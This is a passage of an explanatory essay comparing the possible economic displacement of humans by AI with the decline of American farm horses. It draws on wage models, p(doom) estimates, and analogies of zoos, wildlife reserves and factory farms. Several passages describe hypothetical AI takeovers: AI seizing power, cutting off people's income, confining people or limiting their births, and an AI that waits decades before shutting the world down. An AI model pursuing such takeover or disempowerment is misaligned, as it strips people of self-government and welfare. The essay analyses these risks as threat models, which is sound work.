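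Two disagreements remain. The first is about how likely a good outcome is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that people would survive long after voluntarily giving more and more power to AI, whereas Barnett expects a comfortable retirement. The second is about whether comfort is enough. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves will see a loss even in the bottom-left cell, while Barnett doesn't think a smaller share of influence is bad in itself.

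## Horses and the economic displacement of people

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 87% between 1920 and 1958, as engines made animal labour too expensive. Economists have since asked whether human workers could be displaced in the same way. Barnett expects people to live on property, welfare payments and family support once AI systems do most of the work, whereas American working horses owned no property and had no right to support.

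### From 26 million to 3 million

The decline in horse numbers began off the farms, mostly in towns and cities. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, gives census counts of 3.18 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.71 million in 1920. The number on farms hardly changed, going from 19.83 million to 19.77 million, so the total fell by only 7% even though the number elsewhere fell by nearly half. The department noticed that horses and mules were losing market value and blamed motor vehicles.

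Farms also had 5.4 million mules in 1920. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) put the combined number of horses and mules that year at almost 26 million, close to the highest ever, and reported that it had fallen to less than 3.4 million in 1958.

| Period | Horses and mules at the start | At the end | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1940 | almost 26 million | 14.5 million | 2.9% |
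| 1940 to 1950 | 14.5 million | 7.8 million | 6% |
| 1950 to 1958 | 7.8 million | 3.3 million | 10% |

The US horse and mule population at first declined about as fast as western lowland gorillas are declining now. The decline then sped up, but even at its fastest it was much slower than the collapse of the bison. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, an undated web page, puts the population at just over 3 million in 1960.

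Tractors replaced horses and mules on farms. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news outlet, the agricultural census counted about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered the animals. A farmer with a tractor got more done in a day and often spent less. Csorba cites a 1943 study from the South that found that using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating expenses per acre by up to 50%.

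A horse has to eat even on days when it doesn't work. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and works 100 days, so that each working day costs its owner $1. If a neighbour with a tractor will do the same work for 50 cents a day, the horse's labour is worth only $50 a year. The horse is as strong as ever, but the farmer loses $50 a year by keeping it. Millions of farmers separately made some version of this calculation, and none of them had to want fewer horses in the country.

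At first, the horse population fell largely because farmers bred too few replacements, which can shrink a population without any animal dying early. The USDA estimated that farms had 18.6 million horses at the start of 1923 and 18.3 million a year later, including 1.1 million foals born in between. About 1.5 million horses must therefore have died or left farms during the year, and foals replaced only three quarters of them.

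Later, many horses and mules went to slaughter. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 of them for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. The number peaked at more than 357,000 in 1952. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million between 1940 and 1958, roughly as many as were still on farms at the end of that period. The figures don't give the animals' ages, so some may already have been near the end of their lives.

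Horse numbers have since partly recovered. The web page that gives the 1960 total also gives a current figure of about 10.3 million, though the two figures may not count the same animals. Demand for horses as farm labour has not recovered, and Americans now keep them mainly for riding, racing and companionship.

### Why economists compare workers with horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until tractors replaced them all. Most other economists rejected the idea that machines must reduce the number of jobs. They called it the "lump of labour fallacy" because it assumes there is a fixed amount of work to share out. They argued that machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of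 them and employers need workers to meet the new demand.

Demand for horses, like demand for human workers, once grew as technology advanced. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Someone in 1900 could have cited those 60 years as evidence that new technology increased demand for horses. People travelled far more in the twentieth century, but they used cars instead of horses.

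Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) considers the marginal value of horses, meaning the value of one more horse. Horses were still strong, fast and capable of useful work, but one more horse was not worth its feed and care. The post raises the question of what would happen to people without property if their work also became worth less than their upkeep.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief missed several differences between people and horses. People can own capital, such as shares and land. They can vote for laws that restrict automation or share out its proceeds, and they can revolt. They also want other people to provide some services, such as teaching, coaching, live theatre and friendly bar service.

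The desire for human company is a good reason to expect some paid work to survive, but the pay would depend on who has money to spend. If ten people in a group of 100 own all the machines, receive $1 million a year each, and spend a tenth of that on services from the other 90, the 90 earn an average of about $11,100 a year, or $30 a day. If AI systems owned the machines instead and did not want human services, the 90 would earn nothing this way. Companies' need for customers does not guarantee people an income either, because people matter as customers only if they have money from what they earn or own.

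Unlike horses, people can vote and revolt, although Kulveit and colleagues argue that both powers may weaken as governments come to need people less. The most important difference is that people can own property, but this helps only those who have some. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

They also thought machines were unlikely to replace human labour within a decade, partly because people were better at coming up with useful ideas and clearing tables. Their prediction held for that decade, which has now ended.

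### How wages could fall below the cost of living

If a machine can do a day's work for $5, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $5 for it. Suppose living costs $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. Somebody who worked every day for $5 would earn $1,825 a year, which is $2,555 too little to live on. Somebody without a job would need the full $4,380 from another source, such as $87,600 of capital earning 5% a year.

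A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less other work by doing it than anyone else would. For example, suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 200 meals in a day, while a person can write one report or cook 20 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up half a report for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up a twentieth of a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking.

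Comparative advantage determines which job the person should take, but not what it will pay. The machine can cook a meal for 25 cents, so the 20 meals she cooks a day are worth $5. She earns more by cooking than by writing reports, which would pay 50 cents a day, but she still can't afford to live.

The result changes if nobody can build more machines. Suppose there are too few to write all the reports customers want, and a report sells for $10. A machine then earns $1,000 a day writing reports, and switching it to cooking would cost $5 a meal in lost report sales. The person's 20 meals would be worth up to $100. So comparative advantage can support good wages while machines are scarce, but not if people keep building them until an extra one earns only its running cost.

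The horses that remained on American farms also had tasks that suited them. In 1956, farmers still used horse-drawn planters on about 12% of the land they sowed with corn and cotton planters. Many small cotton and tobacco farms couldn't justify buying a tractor. But Csorba reports that, of the farms that worked their horses or mules that year, about two thirds did so for fewer than ten days.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes the argument with a standard model of the economy. Output is Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows.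 If AI systems can do everything workers do, building more of them adds labour.

The table applies the model to a wage of $100 a day, with a = 0.6. The value of b is 0.4 in the first two rows and 0.3 in the last two, where land, which can't grow, has the remaining share of 0.1.

| What changes | New daily wage |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 100-fold | $16 |
| Labour and capital both grow 100-fold | $100 |
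| Labour and capital both grow 100-fold, but land is fixed | $63 |
| The same, and technology doubles | $126 |

Wages therefore depend heavily on how fast companies can build factories, railways and power stations. If only labour grew, a 200-fold increase would bring the $100 wage down to $12. If capital grew as fast as labour and only land was fixed, both would have to grow more than a billionfold before wages fell that far, even without better technology. At 30% a year, that would take about 80 years.

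Barnett thinks AI systems could easily multiply faster than other capital for a time, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, and he finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years as a result. He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, land and energy would limit production, and adding more AI systems would lower wages.

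In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence. Workers would starve, labour would become scarce, and wages would rise again. AI systems would remove this floor, because they could keep working for the cost of their energy. Something similar happened to horses. Their numbers fell by nearly 90%, but this scarcity didn't make them worth feeding again, because manufacturers kept building tractors.

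Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are judgements rather than results of the model, which gives no dates. Barnett also took into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer human workers.

He stresses that his forecast is about wages, not welfare. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, an essay on their company's blog, go further and predict that wages will collapse while most people become much better off on income from other sources. That is possible in the model too, because total output rises in every row of the table, including the one where wages fall by 84%. But whether most people would be better off depends on who owns the extra output, which the model doesn't specify.

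### What economists' models leave out

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to find work only while human labor can compete with machines on price, and they think people are "destined to lose eventually". While production still needs human thought, people limit how fast the economy can grow, and the model assumes growth of 1.75% a year. Growth of around 30% would require machines to do everything in production or research, including management and political decisions, so on this view explosive growth requires an AI takeover.

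That step is debatable. A board that chose a company's aims once a year and left the rest to AI might barely slow the company down. But competition would still push companies to hand over to AI any decision that did slow them down, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

Growiec and Prettner break the chance of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

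p1 is the chance that AI that can do all valuable work arrives, p2 that it takes over, p3 that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p4 that an AI that starts out well aligned can't correct its goals when circumstances change. If each is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, with 12.5% from AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25% from AI that starts out well aligned.

They then ask how much risk an ideal planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept for faster growth. The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. In their main case, consumption at 100 times the subsistence level provides 90% of the greatest wellbeing possible from consumption. Growth of 30% a year would then add little to the wellbeing people would eventually have anyway, while extinction would destroy all of it. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If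 the benefit of extra consumption fell a little more slowly, so that each doubling added the same amount of wellbeing, the limit would rise to 45%. A result this sensitive to one assumption can't settle whether the risk is worth taking, though many forecasters' estimates of doom are far above 0.28%.

In the model, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting the future at 3% a year leaves everything after year 196 with about 0.28% of the total weight. With a discount rate of 1%, the delay would have to be about 613 years. With no discounting, no delay would be long enough. The planner prefers a later catastrophe mainly because discounting gives less weight to the people who would suffer it. Someone who thinks that people born in 2250 matter as much as people alive now has no reason to accept that trade.

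The calculations ignore how consumption is divided, which is a more serious limitation for the question of displacement. A world where a thousand people own everything and the rest barely survive would score the same as one that shared the same total equally. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that leaving out inequality makes their estimates of harm conservative, and conclude that even AI that cares about human welfare in general could leave large parts of the population worse off. Measuring only the total would also hide what happened to horses, since American farms produced more than ever after most of their horses had gone.

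### The labour market in 2026

There are some signs that AI is affecting jobs, but they are small compared with the displacement of horses. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". In September, Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates.

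Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer may become a teacher or stay at university, and would then count towards the gap in exposed jobs but not as unemployed. Unemployment can therefore stay low even when people end up in work that pays less or that they like less.

Wages are even further from the level that Barnett describes. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. In that case, AI leaves pay in cognitive occupations 11.5% lower than it would otherwise have been and makes pay in other occupations grow faster. A worker in a cognitive occupation who would have earned $100 a day would earn $88.50, while reaching the $12 in the earlier example would take a fall of 88%. Anthropic sells AI systems, so its scenarios aren't independent evidence, but the extreme one is well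 beyond most economists' forecasts.

Horse statistics from 1910 to 1920 show a collapse in one part of the market but hardly any change in the total, which began to fall soon afterward. Steady overall employment figures are therefore only limited reassurance. But workers have also lost ground in particular trades many times, such as handloom weaving, without people in general becoming unemployable, so early figures can look the same in both cases. Stronger evidence of a general decline would be that displaced workers could no longer find other work at a similar wage, and the 2026 figures don't show that on a large scale.

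### Who owns the capital, and who can take it away

If wages fell below subsistence, few people could live on what they now own. The world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, and the poorer half of humanity has about 2% of it, or around $2,400 each. At a 5% return, that would provide about $120 a year, enough for ten days at $12 a day. Even if the $500 trillion were divided equally, each person would have about $61,000, which is less than the $87,600 needed to provide $12 a day at the same return. An automated economy might soon grow enough to close that gap, but the poorer half would still need somebody to give them a share of the growth.

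Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that governments could pay a "robot dividend", and offer Alaska as a model. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays eligible residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans voted two to one to create the fund. A similar fund that owned shares in AI companies could keep everyone comfortable without anyone working.

Alaska also shows how easily such an income can shrink. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022. The state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Most Alaskans had wages to fall back on, and they could vote against him at the next election. People who lived entirely on a dividend would have much more to lose, and their votes might no longer have much influence.

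Shares in a person's own name are harder to cancel than a public payment, but governments can still tax or confiscate them, and managers can mislead shareholders about what a company earns. Barnett himself warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI might then turn out to be bad for human welfare.

Displacement would therefore be most dangerous if the same AI systems, or the few people who controlled them, both owned the capital and ran the institutions that protect everyone else's claims to it. Two neighbours, for example, might each receive $4,380 a year. One gets it from $87,600 in shares, and the courts in her country still enforce her rights against any company or ministry. The other depends on a payment that an AI-run ministry can stop. If it does, he can't support himself by working, because a day's work pays $5.

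## Survival in zoos, reserves and farms

People living on payments that an AI-run ministry can stop are in a similar position to captive animals, which depend on a keeper for food, space and company. Several writers have imagined AI systems keeping people on purpose, but they disagree about how many would survive and why.

The best-known version of the zoo scenario is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's 12 possible futures. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and "lament their fate". Two other futures are gentler. In "Benevolent Dictator", the AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it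 exists. According to IEEE Spectrum, Tegmark asked people to vote online for the future they would prefer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much deadlier version in a Channel 4 interview in September 2026, in which most people would die from losing their habitat, as many wild animals have, and a few would survive for study. The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) presents this as something that will happen, but the article's summary presents it only as a possibility. A month later, a BBC Two series brought the comparison to a wider audience, and The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed it under a headline about gorillas in zoos.

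Greenblatt's shelters are another form of captivity, and keeping people as uploads would be one that takes even fewer resources. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI systems' long-run resources, perhaps a thousand times less than preserving the Earth. A system that gave human survival very little weight would therefore have a reason to choose uploads, the form of survival least like anyone's present life.

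### Zoos and surplus giraffes

Members of the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the main American accrediting body, hold roughly 800,000 animals. These animals get regular meals and veterinary care, and mammals of most species live longer in zoos than in the wild. Elephants have been an exception. In records up to the mid-2000s, female African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of about 17 years. In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median was 36 years, or 56 excluding deaths caused by people.

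Zoos also decide which animals breed, and sometimes which ones live. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because European zoos already had enough giraffes with similar genes. *Individuals Matter*, a review of conservation and welfare in zoos, cites a figure from *Le Monde* that European zoos kill 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year to manage their populations. After the outcry over Marius, the European zoo association revised its statement on culling. Under the revised statement, its members have a duty to each animal, but the good of the population may come first under certain conditions.

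Marius was in danger because he was replaceable. An AI keeper that valued humanity as a species, but not individual people, might regard most of the eight billion people alive as surplus for the same reason.

Even keepers who put the animals first often prevent them from breeding. *The Cetacean Sanctuary* discusses proposals to move dolphins and whales from marine parks to sanctuaries in the sea. It quotes Lori Marino, who writes that sanctuaries are "still part of the captivity spectrum" and should prevent reproduction, so that eventually no captive animals need them. The paper argues against this that denying animals reproduction can be one of the most unnatural things a keeper does. Keepers can prevent breeding with hormones or by separating the sexes. American zoo records on the most common dolphin contraceptive cover 53 females. They include 15 records of a later opportunity to breed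 and nine of a later birth.

Marino's reasoning is humane, since the captive population can end without any dolphin suffering. But an AI system that reasoned the same way about captive people could let humanity die out for those people's own good.

### Free inside the fence

About 17% of the world's land has some legal protection, though many protected areas are badly guarded. Animals in a reserve usually find their own food and mates, but they can't safely leave, and managers may intervene if there are too many of them. Between 1967 and 1994, managers of Kruger National Park in South Africa killed more than 14,000 elephants to keep the population at a size they thought the park could support.

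International pressure, especially from conservation and animal welfare groups, has largely ended the culling of elephants in Africa and donkeys in Australia, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Native and Recombinant Zona Pellucida Immunocontraceptive Vaccines*. The elephants benefited from this dispute among humans but had no part in it. Fences are hard to maintain over large areas, so managers have become interested in contraception.

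*A Reproductive Management Program for an Urban Population of Eastern Grey Kangaroos* describes an attempt to control kangaroo numbers on a Queensland golf course without culling. The kangaroos overgrazed the fairways and came into conflict with people, who let them stay but limited their numbers. In 2003, the team gave contraceptive implants to 92% of the females weighing over 5 kg. Four years later, it treated 86% of the females and sterilised 87% of the males. The number of young in pouches fell by about half. The team had to dart the animals to treat them, and 5% to 10% of those it captured died.

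Limiting births may be good for the animals that remain. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* argues that fewer births reduce competition for food, so more young survive and the average animal probably has a better life. But the effects vary between species. *Wildlife fertility control*, a 2026 review, reports that feral horses given one contraceptive vaccine were in better condition and lived longer, with no significant change in their social behaviour. Female white-tailed deer given a similar vaccine kept coming back into season because they never conceived. This lengthened the breeding season and may have exhausted the males in particular.

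People would probably mind such limits much more than kangaroos do. China restricted most urban couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015, and enforcement included forced abortions and sterilisations. The policy caused great distress even among families with plenty to eat.

### The most numerous bird in the world

About 22.7 billion chickens are alive at any one time, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*. That is about 15 times the population of the red-billed quelea, the most common wild bird. In 2009, Europe's 1.9 billion chickens outnumbered its 144 most common wild bird species combined.

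Most chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks. European Union rules allow up to 42 kg of birds per square metre, which gives a 2.5 kg chicken slightly less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. Breeders have selected these birds for rapid growth. At eight weeks old, a commercial breed from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one from 1957. Partly as a result, many find walking difficult. In a large British survey published in 2008, more than a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old.

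Chickens are in no danger of extinction, and farming has given them a larger population than any bird could reach in the wild, but this is little benefit to a bird that can hardly walk. If AI systems kept 25 billion people in similar conditions because their bodies or labour were useful, there would be three times as many people as now, and the species would be safer from extinction than ever. Hardly anyone would prefer this to a takeover that left one billion people living well.

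Survival is therefore a poor measure of harm. It can also be misleading because a species can survive after losing most of its members.

### How little is left for wild mammals

Ecologists often compare groups of animals by biomass, or total weight, because it reflects how much food and space they use better than a headcount does. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and two colleagues published an influential estimate of the biomass of all life on Earth. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, they calculated that people had more than quadrupled the total biomass of large land mammals, counting humans and livestock. The paper describes the figure for the time before humans as very uncertain.

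Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) uses newer estimates from a team led by Lior Greenspoon. The last column shows each group's weight divided by the number of people.

| Group | Share of mammal biomass | Weight per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 59% | 82 kg |
| Humans | 36% | 50 kg |
| Wild marine mammals | 3% | 4 kg |
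| Wild land mammals | 2% | 3 kg |

The figures for wild mammals are the least certain. Critics inferred that 158 species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, called the implied populations unreasonably high and noted that ten species made up about 85% of the weight. Adding all 55 million tonnes would still bring wild mammals to only about a tenth of the total. Poultry also outweigh wild birds, though wild birds' share could be from 14% to 44%.

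Much of the change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute estimates that wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes. The combined weight of humans and domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

Barnett expects economic growth to make people richer even as AI systems take a larger share of the total. But a group whose share shrinks can end up with less even when the total grows, as happened to wild mammals. Total mammal biomass has nearly tripled since the 1850s, largely thanks to fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops, but the biomass of wild mammals, which had no way to claim any of the growth, has fallen sharply.

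Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their biomass since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct. Counting only extinctions would miss nearly all of this loss.

### Why pigs and dogs live so differently

Pigs and dogs both far outnumber their wild relatives. Farmed pigs together weigh about as much as all the world's marine mammals. There may be around a billion dogs, including strays, and together they weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. In many countries, people keep pigs in crowded sheds and dogs as pets in their homes. Both animals are intelligent and social, so this difference in how they live has little to do with their intelligence.

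Pigs are useful to farmers, who therefore have a reason to keep many of them, but also to spend as little as possible on each one. Animals can also stop being useful, as working horses did. Many people keep dogs because they like them, which usually leads to better care. But that affection depends on the owners' tastes, and people who find flat faces appealing have bred pugs that struggle to breathe.

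Animals that are neither useful nor loved may survive because removing them would be expensive or unpopular, or by luck. Rare cranes spend the winter in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea because the two armies keep nearly everyone else out. This protection is accidental, and a peace treaty could weaken it.

### Would people be worth keeping?

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to remove people. Machines work best in a cold vacuum and badly around water, so they would prefer space to Earth's surface. People also provide useful, cheap labour. They already build data centres, expand power supplies, mine rare earths and work late to improve AI systems. Stock jokes that a cunning AI would have asked them to do this.

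The point about space is only partly reassuring, because AI systems would probably have to build their first rockets and factories on Earth, where the mines and chip plants are. They could make the planet unlivable before moving most of their industry into space.

If people survived because they were useful, they would be more like farm animals than zoo animals. Their treatment might depend on their jobs. Chip designers probably do better work when they are healthy and willing, so an AI system that relied on them would have reason to treat them well. It would have less reason to treat miners well if it could easily replace them.

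Stock's account of how an AI could get rid of people shows how this usefulness might end, though Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios. The AI waits for 100 years while people connect it to everything and train robots to do all the work that humans now do. Then, without warning, it turns itself off and the world goes dark. By the end of the 100 years, people in this scenario would no longer be useful and would depend completely on the systems they had served.

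In *Good News for Earth*, the journalist Andrew Revkin hypothesizes that people might be valuable as a source of information. A system that thrives on energy and information should therefore value a planet full of living things, with humans "among the conserved species". Even if he is right, an interest in information would protect variety more than numbers. A system that wanted 10,000 people to study would need only one in every 820,000 people now alive. That is close to Kokotajlo's scenario, and everyone else would be surplus, as Marius was.

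AI systems might also keep people out of affection, since they learn from so much human writing. This affection could harm people as ours harmed pugs, for example if an AI replaced people with an improved version, as Soares expects. One critic of Greenblatt thinks a system with a distorted version of human values would be most likely to keep crude simulated people who praise its work all day.

People have one advantage over every animal in these comparisons because they can explain what they want. This would help if an AI system cared about their wishes, since it could ask them. Otherwise, the system would mostly use what people told it to work out how to manage them.

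### The four measures of harm

Zoos, reserves and farms would harm people in different ways. In the table, the zoo keeps only a few people for study, the reserve is large enough for most of humanity, and the farm is run as cheaply as possible.

| Measure | Zoo | Reserve | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | nearly everyone | possibly few | many people dying young |
| Welfare of survivors | healthy but confined | perhaps close to life today | very poor |
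| Control over their own future | almost none | daily life, but not borders or births | none |
| Long-run value | depends on what AI systems do elsewhere | the same | the same, minus generations of suffering |

If an AI kept the few remaining humans in a zoo, the number of people killed would depend on how the population became so small. The AI could massacre most people, or it could limit births and kill no one. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Starting from 8.2 billion, there would be about 8 million people after ten generations and about 8,000 after twenty, which would take some 600 years.

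Welfare could also fall lower than it does on a farm, where the farmer has no interest in an animal's suffering for its own sake. Greenblatt notes that some outcomes for living people could be as bad as death or worse, for example if an AI harmed them to threaten someone who cared about them.

Farming can also do permanent harm. Meat chickens now grow so fast that many would soon die even if someone set them free and fed them well. If AI systems bred people for particular work or temperaments over many generations, their descendants might be unable to run their own affairs after the systems were gone.

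### Could a comfortable captivity be tolerable?

Suppose AI systems put everyone in a pleasant reserve with good hospitals, where people could run their own towns but not leave the Earth or have more than two children. This would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and people would otherwise have built a much better future, unless the AI systems built an equally valuable one.

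People in the reserve would also have no protection if its keepers changed their minds. Marius was well fed until the day the zoo killed him, and the keepers could decide at any time that the land was better suited to something else.

Most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, yet many would say their lives are going well because of their families, friends and work. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean live by hunting and fishing and have repeatedly driven away visitors. Indian law bans outsiders from approaching, so the islanders' independence depends on a government they had no part in choosing and may know nothing about, but it would be odd to call their lives a catastrophe. For someone who is now hungry or living through a war, a peaceful reserve could be a great improvement.

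The islanders want to be left alone, but many people elsewhere want to travel, found companies, settle other planets or change their governments. These people would resent a limit even if they never tested it. Later generations might mind less. *Integrating Individual Animal and Population Welfare in Zoos and Aquariums* notes that animals from captive breeding programmes tend to adapt better to human care than animals from the wild. People born in the reserve might be as content as their great-grandparents were outside it, though partly because they knew of nothing else.

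"Protector God" makes the same problem harder because everyone in it feels free. If only experience matters, it may be close to ideal. But someone who cares about actually making decisions, not just feeling that they do, has lost something important without knowing it.

A well-kept captivity could therefore be tolerable for the people living in it and still destroy most of the long-run value of humanity's future. The objection that people have a right to govern themselves would apply even if the captivity were comfortable.

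AI systems could establish a zoo or reserve within weeks of seizing power by moving human survivors into shelters while industry expanded. After a gradual takeover, people might accept AI-run housing because it was cheap, then rules about where to live, and finally limits on how many children they could have. The gradual route would give people more time to secure legal protections, though these would help only if they were still binding. Both routes might lead to much the same result. Bison populations collapsed quickly and mountain gorillas lost their forest over generations, but many of the surviving animals in both cases now live within boundaries set by people.
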